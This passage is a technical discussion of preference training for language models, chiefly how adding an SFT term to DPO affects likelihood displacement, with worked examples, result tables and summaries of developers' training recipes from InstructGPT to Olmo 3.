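Raising $\beta$ does limit how far training goes. To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.127, the difference between the log-ratios has to reach 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. The model travels a shorter distance but still heads the same way, at least as far as one pair is concerned. (Over a batch, $\beta$ can also change the balance between pairs.)

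An SFT term with weight $\lambda$ changes the direction, because it raises the chosen response without lowering the rejected one. In RPO, $\lambda$ is $\eta\beta$. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ as the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as before, a small step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$w\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big) + \lambda\, \|g_w\|^2$$

Razin and colleagues derive this for a single pair. The last part is never negative, so it always works against displacement. For example, if the two responses are similar and the rejected one is longer, we might have $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 2$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.3$. At the start of training, $w = \beta/2$. The table shows the changes per unit of learning rate.

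| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | −0.015 | −0.035 | +0.020 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | −0.030 | −0.070 | +0.040 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$, with an SFT term, $\lambda = 0.02$ | +0.005 | −0.009 | +0.014 |

Doubling $\beta$ at first makes the chosen response's probability fall twice as fast. The SFT term makes that probability rise, but because the two responses are similar, it also keeps the rejected response's probability from falling as much, so the gap between them grows more slowly.

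The "No" and "Never" example shows the same change of direction. After two moves, DPO still pushes the hidden vector along (−0.5, 1), away from disagreement. An SFT term on "No" pushes it along (1.07, 0.02), almost straight towards disagreement. Moving the hidden vector by that amount would raise the logit of "No" by about 1.1 and lower the logit of "Yes" by about the same amount.

### What the guarantee for RPO requires

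Liu and colleagues prove that their method finds a policy almost as good as any policy the dataset covers. The possible shortfall in average true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs, so halving that shortfall takes four times as much data.

A dataset covers a target policy if any reward function that is accurate on the dataset's pairs is also accurate when comparing the target's responses with the baseline's. Formally, the average error in those comparisons must be at most a finite constant $C$ times the root-mean-square error on the dataset's pairs. This requirement is partial because the data need to cover only the good policy, not every bad response. In the three-response example, the dataset covers the policy that always gives a, even though it contains nothing about c.

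The bound is very loose for realistic numbers. It contains the factor $(1 + e^R)^2$, where rewards range from 0 to $R$. If $R$ is 5 and there are 60,000 pairs, about as many as UltraFeedback has prompts, the bound on the shortfall is above 50, even though no policy can fall short by more than 5. The theorem supports the idea that more data helps, but it can't be used to predict how good a particular model will be.

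Several of the proof's conditions are also hard to establish for a neural network. Swapping the maximum and minimum requires the set of candidate rewards to have a property close to convexity. Linear reward models have this property, but a network of fixed size may not, because it may be unable to represent the average of two rewards that it can represent separately. The proof also assumes that human labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true reward is among the candidates. Coverage is hard to check when a dataset contains only two of the astronomical number of possible responses to each prompt, and $C$ may be enormous.

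The theorem also concerns the exact solution of the optimisation problem, but developers stop gradient descent after a few passes through the data, and likelihood displacement depends on how the network's shared parameters change during training. Finally, the theorem gives an upper bound on how badly DPO with an SFT term can do, but it doesn't prove that DPO alone does worse on real data.

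## Experiments with an SFT term in preference training

The first methods to combine an SFT loss with a preference loss had no reference model, so only the SFT loss kept the policy close to good text. Later methods used both an SFT loss and a reference model, which let researchers test what the SFT term adds to DPO.

### Early ranking losses

RRHF (2023) takes several responses to each prompt and orders them by reward. If $\ell_i$ is the average log-probability per token of response $i$ and $r_i$ is its reward, the loss is

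$$\sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; \ell_i - \ell_j) \; - \; \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$$

A pair adds to the first part of the loss only when the worse response is more likely. The second part is ordinary SFT on the response with the highest reward.

SLiC-HF (2023) works on pairs and asks for a margin $\delta$ between the two log-probabilities:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{SFT}} \mid x)$$

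Here $y_{\text{SFT}}$ is a target from the SFT data and $\lambda$ is the weight of the SFT term.

CPO (2024), which its developers designed for machine translation, removes the reference model from DPO and adds cross-entropy on the chosen response:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

ORPO, from the same year, follows the same plan with odds in place of probabilities.

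Suppose two responses have the same length and the chosen one's log-probability is higher by 2. With $\delta = 1$, the ranking terms of RRHF and SLiC-HF are both zero, so training on this pair is plain SFT. With $\beta = 0.1$, CPO's preference term is still 0.598 and continues to widen the gap between the two log-probabilities.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) compared several of these losses on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent. Both models had already undergone SFT on UltraChat.

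| Loss | SFT term | Reference model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | yes | no | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| CPO | yes | no | 13.1 | 22.3 |
| DPO | no | yes | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| SimPO | no | no | 27.3 | 30.7 |

An SFT term is not enough to make a good preference loss, and SimPO did best here with neither an SFT term nor a reference model. But the losses differ in several ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT term. CPO was also ahead of DPO on Llama 3 before the correction for length, by 24.6% to 21.9%.

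### Two results from 2024 that spread the idea

Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, made the cleanest early comparison. In each round, the current model writes many worked solutions to each problem. A program compares their final answers with the known one, and the researchers pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

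where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the correct solution and $\lambda$ is 1. The trained model writes the solutions for the next round.

The experiments started from Llama 2 70B Chat, which solved 55.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. One round of DPO raised this to 61.8% without the SFT term and 73.1% with it. Four rounds with the term raised it to 81.6%. Running SFT on the correct solutions before DPO, instead of adding the term, gave only 60.3%. The probability the model assigned to correct solutions rose during DPO with the term and fell without it.

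Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, found that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response when the two responses in a pair hardly differ, such as two solutions to the same problem with one changed number. The responses are identical up to that number, so DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel there. DPO works as intended at the number itself, but the probability can fall on the words after it, which are the same in both responses but follow slightly different contexts.

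Suppose the next word is "apples", and the model gives it a probability of 0.95 after the right number and 0.90 after the wrong one. The push on a target's logit is one minus its probability, so the chosen response pushes "apples" up by 0.05 and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.10. If the network processes the two contexts in nearly the same way, the net push on this correct word is 0.05 downward, and a long solution contains many such words.

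Their remedy, DPO-Positive, penalises the chosen response only when it has fallen below its reference probability. With $h$ as the log-ratio to the reference model, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -h(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 1 from its value under the reference model, and the rejected one's by 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss on that pair is 0.598, down from its starting value of 0.693. With $\lambda$ at 5, the DPO-Positive loss is 0.854, so the same change raises the loss. When the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model, DPO-Positive weights the gradient of its log-probability $1 + \lambda$ times as heavily as that of the rejected response. When it is more likely, the loss is the same as DPO's. An SFT term, by contrast, keeps pushing up the chosen response's probability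 however likely it already is.

Razin and colleagues later found that edit distance did not predict displacement on UltraFeedback. The two findings are compatible. Displacement is caused by similar hidden vectors, and similar wording is only one way to get them. Nearly identical texts have nearly identical hidden vectors, but few pairs in a chat dataset are that close.

### Gains on general chat

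Liu and colleagues tested RPO in place of DPO on Zephyr β and on a second Zephyr model, which Hugging Face built from Google's Gemma and trained on a small mixed preference dataset. They followed the published training recipes for both, so they did not choose the baseline settings themselves, as the ORPO researchers partly did.

DPO made the preferred responses much less likely during training, and the SFT term greatly reduced the drop in likelihood. Liu and colleagues also report that RPO beat DPO on prompts like those in training, on AlpacaEval 2.0, and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers a model scores from 1 to 10.

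The sweep by Yuan and colleagues suggests that an SFT term helps only slightly on chat and needs a small weight. They combined DPO with cross-entropy on the chosen response, tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the cross-entropy term, and found 0.03 best on AlpacaEval 2.0. All the models in this table started from the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

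| Training | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term, weight 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The paper proposes HyPO, so the researchers had no incentive to make the SFT term look good. But they picked the best of five weights on the same benchmark they reported, which biases the result in the term's favor. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 1.5 points on a win rate near 25%. A gain of 1.8 points on one measure and none on the other is therefore weak evidence that the term helps. The paper doesn't give the scores at the other four weights, so a weight of 0.1 may have scored nearly as well or much worse.

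### What a weight of 0.5 means

Yuan and colleagues stopped at a weight of 0.5 because the SFT term was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the SFT loss before weighting must have been about 1.4. A sum over a response of several hundred tokens would have been in the hundreds. They therefore presumably averaged the loss per token, although their formula shows a sum.

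Averaging makes the term much weaker than its weight suggests. At the start of training, DPO pushes the log-probability of the whole chosen response with a weight of $\beta/2$. An SFT term averaged over $|y_w|$ tokens pushes it with a weight of $\lambda/|y_w|$. The ratio of the SFT push to the DPO push is therefore

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\beta\, |y_w|}$$

If the preference loss is also averaged per token, the length cancels and the ratio is $2\lambda/\beta$. The table compares three experiments on this scale. One of them, from *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026), averaged both losses per token. The response lengths are rough assumptions. The $\beta$ of 0.01 is the value Yuan and colleagues give for their direct comparison of DPO with HyPO.

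| Experiment | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Tokens in the response | SFT push relative to DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, maths | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Yuan and colleagues, chat, best weight | 0.01 | 0.03 | 300 | 0.02 |
| Yuan and colleagues, chat, highest weight | 0.01 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.33 |
| Yuan, exact formats | 0.5 | 0.5 | any | 2 |

The SFT term has six times as strong an influence on training in one experiment as in another, although both give it a weight of 0.5. A developer who copies a weight from a paper, such as the 0.2 that Meta used for Llama 3, also has to copy $\beta$ and the averaging.

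In the earlier example of two similar responses, DPO alone made the chosen response less likely, and the ratio has to exceed 0.3 to prevent that. At 0.02, the SFT term would hardly slow the decline. So if the small gain on chat is real, it may have little to do with preventing displacement.

The ratio also changes during training. DPO's push on a pair fades once the model has learned it, while the SFT push fades only as the target tokens approach a probability of 1. In Yuan's set-up, the SFT push on the chosen response starts twice as strong as the DPO push. It is about 21 times as strong when the scaled margin on a pair reaches 3, and about 1,100 times as strong at a margin of 7, so the last part of training is nearly pure SFT for pairs that the model has learned well.

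### A pre-registered study of exact formats

Yuan used the RPO objective to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, for questions about company filings. The training changed only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.034% of the model's parameters. Yuan ran it eight times with different random seeds and fixed the criteria for success before starting six of the runs. (The dates of that plan come from the author's own records, with no independent timestamp.)

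The preference data had 647 synthetic pairs. In 447, the chosen response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 200, both responses were short commands to a software tool, and the rejected one named the wrong tool.

The results fit the pattern that the SFT term should produce. The log-probability of the chosen responses barely changed, rising by 0.052 per token by the end, while that of the rejected responses fell by 14.2 per token. At every checkpoint, over 96% of the margin came from suppressing rejected responses.

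Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with 160 questions each.

| Task | Correct before | Correct after | Change in points | Change in log-probability of the correct answer, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool command | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −1.47 |

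The plan counted a task as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay within 5 points of zero, and it also required a check on each run. Many studies report no significant loss, which can mean that they had too little data to detect one. Yuan's criterion instead requires evidence that any change is small. Extraction passed. The tool commands narrowly failed because one of the two intervals reached −5.31, and the sorting task failed in every run.

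The model did worse on the sorting task partly because it didn't always follow the answer format. Midway through training, 19.6% of its answers were not valid categories, and some were invented, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". That share fell to 10.6% by the end of training, while the share of answers that were valid categories but wrong kept rising and reached 25.8%.

Measured accuracy also depended on the scoring rule. Midway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under strict string matching, but 98.8% when Yuan accepted "1" for "Item 1".

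The main limit of the study is that it has no run without the SFT term. It therefore cannot show that the term kept the chosen responses likely, because their likelihood might have stayed flat anyway on pairs that are so easy to tell apart. It also cannot show whether the term reduced the damage, had no effect on it or caused some of it. The term could plausibly have caused some, because it trained the model to write the chosen responses, most of which were about 200 words of prose, while the sorting task requires a single label. Yuan makes no claim about which part of the loss caused the damage.

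The study also used only one small model, one kind of synthetic data and three tasks, too few to establish why some tasks suffered more. Some of the early loss may be due to the learning rate, which began at its full value. The margin depended on numerical precision. It was about 7 on the compressed copy of the model used in training, but only about 3 when Yuan loaded the same added weights onto the uncompressed model. The chosen responses ended up nearly flat in both cases.

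Even so, the last column of the table weakens the case for the SFT term as a general safeguard. The term is a loss on the chosen responses, which stayed likely. But the correct answers in the sorting task were not among the chosen responses, and the probability of each of their tokens fell by more than a factor of four on average.

### Rehearsing the original demonstrations

The sorting labels were in Yuan's SFT data but not in the preference data. The model learned a skill during SFT and lost much of it during preference training, a problem known as forgetting. An SFT term on chosen responses trains the model only on what those responses contain. To protect other skills, a developer can keep training on the original demonstrations.

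*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen et al., 2024) argues for training on the SFT and preference data together. Suppose a model had one parameter $\theta$, an SFT loss of $(\theta - 1)^2$ and a preference loss of $(\theta + 1)^2$. Training on the SFT loss and then on the preference loss to convergence gives $\theta = -1$, where the two losses average 2. Training on both at once gives $\theta = 0$, where they average 1. More steps in either stage would not close the gap, because the second stage minimizes only the preference loss.

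Fernando and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model, that sequential training on some datasets produces a model that stays worse than the best compromise between the SFT and DPO objectives by a fixed amount, however long each stage lasts. The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, as when a developer fine-tunes a finished chat model on new material. SFT usually comes first, but they say that forgetting happens in that order too, and that DPO's KL constraint cannot prevent it because the SFT and preference data come from different distributions.

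Adding the two losses together at every step would solve the problem, but it takes much more memory when they use different data. Their first method, ALRIGHT, chooses at random before each step. With probability $p$ it makes a DPO update and otherwise an SFT update, so the average objective is

$$p\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-p)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

and each step costs no more than usual. The other method, MAXRIGHT, adapts the choice during training. (An SFT term on the chosen response avoids most of the extra cost in another way, because DPO has to compute that response's probability anyway.)

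Fernando and colleagues report that, with Llama 3 8B, their methods improved on sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by up to 31% in win rate on the preference data, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Typical gains were presumably smaller. The methods are meant to reduce the kind of loss that Yuan found on the sorting task, but nobody has tried them on that task.

### How strong the reference model should be

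The SFT term adds to the anchor that DPO already has, its reference model. That anchor can reduce the weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Yuan and colleagues call a pair pessimistic if the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability is higher by 3 under the reference model, and training has cut this lead to 1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but DPO measures its improvement over the reference model, which is 2. With $\beta$ at 1, the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. A loss with no reference model would still give it a weight of 0.73.

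HyPO changes one part of the DPO loss. If $\Delta_\theta$ is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model, it replaces $\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with

$$\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

The loss omits the reference model on pessimistic pairs and is ordinary DPO on all others. This change raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by 4.5 points, while adding an SFT term raised it by 0.4 points. The difference makes sense because an SFT term tends to raise the probability of both responses in a pair.

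A better reference model does not remove pessimistic pairs. When Yuan and colleagues trained an SFT version of Llama 3 8B further with SimPO and used it as the reference, about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs were still pessimistic. Some of these pairs probably count as pessimistic because the chosen responses are longer, since the calculation used total log-probabilities, which tend to fall with length. HyPO may therefore favour long answers to some extent. Its win rate was 6.6 points higher than DPO's before correction for length and 4.5 points higher after it.

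Stronger reference models still helped. HyPO's corrected win rate rose from 28.8% to 33.2% when its reference was the SimPO-trained model instead of the SFT model. In the same comparison, TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, reached 31.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO with a fixed reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar to the model being trained.

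HyPO's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, is a poor measure of its one-line change. HyPO used a SimPO-trained reference, which requires an extra round of preference training, and DPO did not have the same advantage in the main comparison. The 4.5-point gain with the ordinary SFT reference is a fairer measure.

### Changing the loss instead

Pipano and colleagues call penalty terms like the one in DPO-Positive ad hoc and object that they add another weight to tune. Replacing the KL penalty as described earlier gives their loss, SquaredPO, which needs no extra term. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the model before this training. They also tested χPO, an earlier method that adds a squared penalty to the KL divergence.

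| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Training for too long seriously damaged the model under DPO but not under SquaredPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. However, after four passes of SquaredPO the model was only about as good as it was before training, with a win rate of 51%. The experiment therefore shows that the loss is safe, but gives little evidence that it teaches preferences. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so it may be able to do better. After one pass, the two methods had almost the same scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

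SquaredPO and the gated gradients of Mouiche and Bahi limit how far a response's probability can fall, while an SFT term trains the model to make a target text more probable. Pipano and colleagues did not run DPO with an SFT term, so their results don't show which approach is better.

### Whose text the model imitates

The usefulness of an SFT term is limited by the quality of the responses it trains on. Some of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than the one being trained. Because cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on unlikely tokens, a large weight on the SFT term would devote much of a good chat model's training to imitating the style of the models that wrote the chosen responses.

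It may also learn the preferences more slowly, as in the earlier example, where the term slowed the growth of the gap between two similar responses.

Developers can avoid the first drawback by training the term on responses from the initial model instead of the chosen ones, as Liu and colleagues point out. The term's average is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the term's average gradient is zero. It begins to affect training only when the policy becomes less likely to produce responses that the initial model would write. So the term only keeps the policy close to the initial model, and it adds no information about which answers are good.

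The source of the text also helps to explain why a large weight suits reasoning. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, the model had written every chosen solution itself, and a program had confirmed the final answer. Imitating such a solution is safe and does not require the model to learn anyone else's style. Imitation also directly serves the goal of reaching a correct answer, since one wrong step can spoil a whole solution. In addition, two solutions to the same problem share much of their text, and DPO is most likely to make both less probable when they overlap in this way.

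Imitating the chosen response helps less in chat, because a question has many good answers. If the model becomes less likely to produce one wording, no harm is done as long as the probability goes to another good answer. The chosen response is also often off-policy and sometimes mediocre. A small weight on the SFT term, like the best one in the sweep, limits how strongly training pulls the model towards such text.

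When a task requires an exact format, a heavily weighted SFT term should help if the chosen responses contain that format, because a single wrong token makes the output useless. If they don't contain it, as in Yuan's sorting task, no weight can directly preserve the format, and a larger weight may teach the model to write prose instead of a label. Mixing in demonstrations of the format is then more promising than raising the weight.

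This account fits the results, but they come from experiments with different models, losses and units. Confirming it would require testing a range of weights, including zero, on all three kinds of task with the same model.

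## What developers' published recipes show

Developers' technical reports are best read as observations of systems that worked. They show which methods a team trusted at full scale, and a few include experiments too expensive for most outside researchers to run.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with help from about 40 contractors. The SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts with written answers. For the reward model, labellers ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Reinforcement learning with PPO used another 31,000 prompts, without labels.

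During SFT, OpenAI's model began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by its cross-entropy loss on held-out ones. A developer using only that loss to decide when to stop would have stopped there, but OpenAI trained for 16 passes because more training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

One possible explanation is that the model came to favor one wording over equally common alternatives. Suppose that at one point in an answer, half of all writers use one word, half use a synonym, and a third word would be a mistake. Early in training, the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so its average loss on the writers' choices is 0.80. Later, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The loss has risen to 1.26, but the model makes the mistake a tenth as often.

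Ouyang and colleagues also chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score, which they found more predictive of human preference than validation loss. Even the SFT baseline therefore used some information from comparisons. They started RLHF from a different model, trained with only two passes through the demonstrations and with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

Labellers ranked the RLHF models highest, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, and plain GPT-3. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table gives results for the largest models.

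| Model | Compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 after SFT on the demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's data | GPT-3 after SFT on the demonstrations | 30% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data | GPT-3 after SFT on the demonstrations | 27% |

The last two rows compare SFT models with each other, so they isolate the value of the new demonstrations in a way that InstructGPT's win over FLAN and T0 could not. The FLAN and T0 versions were each trained on about a million examples and still lost to a model trained on about 13,000 prompts. The test prompts came from the same service as the training prompts, which helped the SFT model, but OpenAI wanted a model for that service's customers.

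The order of the two middle models is less certain. InstructGPT won about as often against the SFT model as against the prompted GPT-3, so these figures alone don't establish that SFT is better than a good prompt. In one special test, on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the SFT model was the least toxic, but labellers liked its continuations least, perhaps because they were very short or degenerate.

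A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the advantage of RLHF was not limited to the labellers who had produced it. However, the RLHF models were trained with rankings for 33,000 more prompts and about 12 times as much compute as the SFT model (60 petaflop/s-days against 4.9, both small beside GPT-3's 3,640). OpenAI did not report how well SFT would have done if the contractors had spent the same effort on more demonstrations.

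### A likelihood term on pretraining text

RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some academic tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit the damage, OpenAI added a likelihood term to the objective and called the result PPO-ptx:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(u)\big]$$

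The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty. In the second part, $u$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8, and used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes.

The added term is the pretraining loss, and $u$ is ordinary text with no prompt or chosen response. An SFT term on chosen responses keeps particular good answers likely, whereas PPO-ptx retrains the model on what it learned before SFT. PPO-ptx is therefore closer to mixing old demonstrations into preference training, the remedy that Fernando and colleagues later studied.

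The term reduced the performance losses on all the affected tasks and hardly changed labellers' preferences. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but remained behind on two reading tests and on translation. Raising the KL penalty worked less well. It cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores, even when the penalty measured distance from GPT-3 itself. This is probably because the penalty applies to answers to customers' prompts, so it constrains those answers directly but affects reading comprehension only through shared parameters.

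### Llama 2 and the limits of writing

Meta began fine-tuning Llama 2 on public instruction data, found that much of it lacked variety and quality, and got better results from fewer, carefully written demonstrations. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. They had compared human answers with the SFT model's own samples on 180 examples, and the samples were often as good. Meta therefore moved its annotation effort to preference comparisons and collected about 1.4 million of them, or about 51 for each demonstration.

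Touvron and colleagues report that many of them at first preferred supervised data because it gives a denser signal. They changed their minds partly because annotators differ widely in how well they write, and an SFT model learns the whole range, including the worst answers. The skill of the best annotators also limits how good the model can become. People are more consistent when they compare two answers, so a reward model soon learns to give the bad ones low scores. They can also judge writing that they could not have produced.

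The first point follows from cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in the data. The ceiling applies to training on the annotators' text, not to SFT in general. If the model writes many answers and a judge selects the best, SFT can train on text better than any annotator's. Meta did this with Llama 2. Up to the fourth of five successive versions, its "RLHF" consisted only of rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning on the selected answers, and Meta added PPO afterwards. Most of Llama 2's early preference training therefore used the SFT loss, and a reward model supplied the comparisons.

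Consistent judgement also depends on a clear difference between the answers. Meta's reward model for safety agreed with annotators on 94.3% of safety pairs in which they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 55.3%, close to guessing, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Touvron and colleagues do not say how often the samples matched the human answers in quality across the 180 examples, and equalling hired annotators is a modest standard.

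Repeated SFT on selected answers also caused a regression in the third version, which was trained only on samples from the second and became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. It says this solved the problem but gives no figures.

### Llama 3's SFT term

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta replaced PPO with DPO and ran six rounds of training. In each round, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. Meta ran SFT on these answers together with synthetic and some human-written data. It then ran DPO on recent preference pairs, using only those in which annotators had rated the chosen answer better or significantly better. In Meta's tests, DPO needed less compute than PPO and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions.

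Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. The first excluded special formatting tokens, such as those that mark the start or end of a message. These tokens occur in both responses of a pair, so DPO tries to raise and lower the probability of the same token at once. Meta suspected that this conflict was why the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly when the loss included these tokens.

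The other change was an SFT term on the chosen response with a weight of 0.2. Meta said it added the term to preserve the desired format and to stop the log-probability of chosen responses from falling. It credited experiments from earlier that year on reasoning and on near-identical pairs. Meta did not report scores with and without either change.

The strength of the SFT term is also uncertain, because it depends on whether Meta averaged or summed the SFT loss over tokens. Llama 3 used a $\beta$ of 0.1, and the responses in its preference data averaged 284 tokens. If Meta averaged the loss, as in the reasoning experiment it followed, the SFT push on a chosen response at the start of training was about 1.4% of the DPO push. If it summed the loss, the SFT push was four times the DPO push. In the earlier example of two similar responses, averaging would not prevent displacement, but summing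 would prevent it easily.

Meta also tried training its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, on the model's own coding answers. This did not help and could even make the model worse. Unselected samples from a model contain no information about which of them are good, so the model can learn little from SFT on them. The team then ran the generated programs, tested them and asked the model to correct its failures. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The team used only solutions that passed every check as SFT targets.

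### When imitation stops helping

Open recipes of 2025 kept SFT and DPO and added a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the order of the institute's earlier Tülu 3 recipe. Its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the fullest account of what each stage contributes.

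Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples, roughly 175 times the number of SFT prompts used for InstructGPT. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning. The DPO stage used 200,000 pairs, so demonstrations outnumbered comparisons by 11 to 1, whereas Llama 2 used more comparisons than demonstrations. One likely reason for the difference is cost, since people had to write Llama 2's demonstrations, while a model can write millions.

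For Olmo 3 Think, the developers took each chosen response from Qwen3 32B and each rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and no person or model judged the pairs. They then compared DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen responses, starting both from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model.

| Training | Average of ten tests | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
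|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT lowered the score on every test, while DPO with the same chosen responses raised the average. The experiment repeats Tajwar and colleagues' 2024 comparison on a model already trained on far more demonstrations. It is strong evidence that the rejected responses contributed to the improvement.

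*Olmo 3* suggests that further SFT failed because the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. This is a conjecture, and it is less obvious given that Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests, well above the model that imitated it. A different mix of prompts or an unsuitable learning rate could also have caused the drop. Precise instruction following fell after both kinds of training, so the chosen responses may have caused that decline.

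The main account of this stage mentions no SFT term. Such a term may matter less here, since displacement is worst when the two responses are similar, and answers from a strong and a very weak model presumably differ greatly. The developers also found it important to stop DPO early, which limits how far any likelihood can fall.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The third training stage of Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked answers where they could, and a language model graded the chat. After release, the developers continued the 32-billion-parameter run from 750 steps to 2,300 and published the result as Olmo 3.1. The table shows its percentage scores after each stage.

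| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
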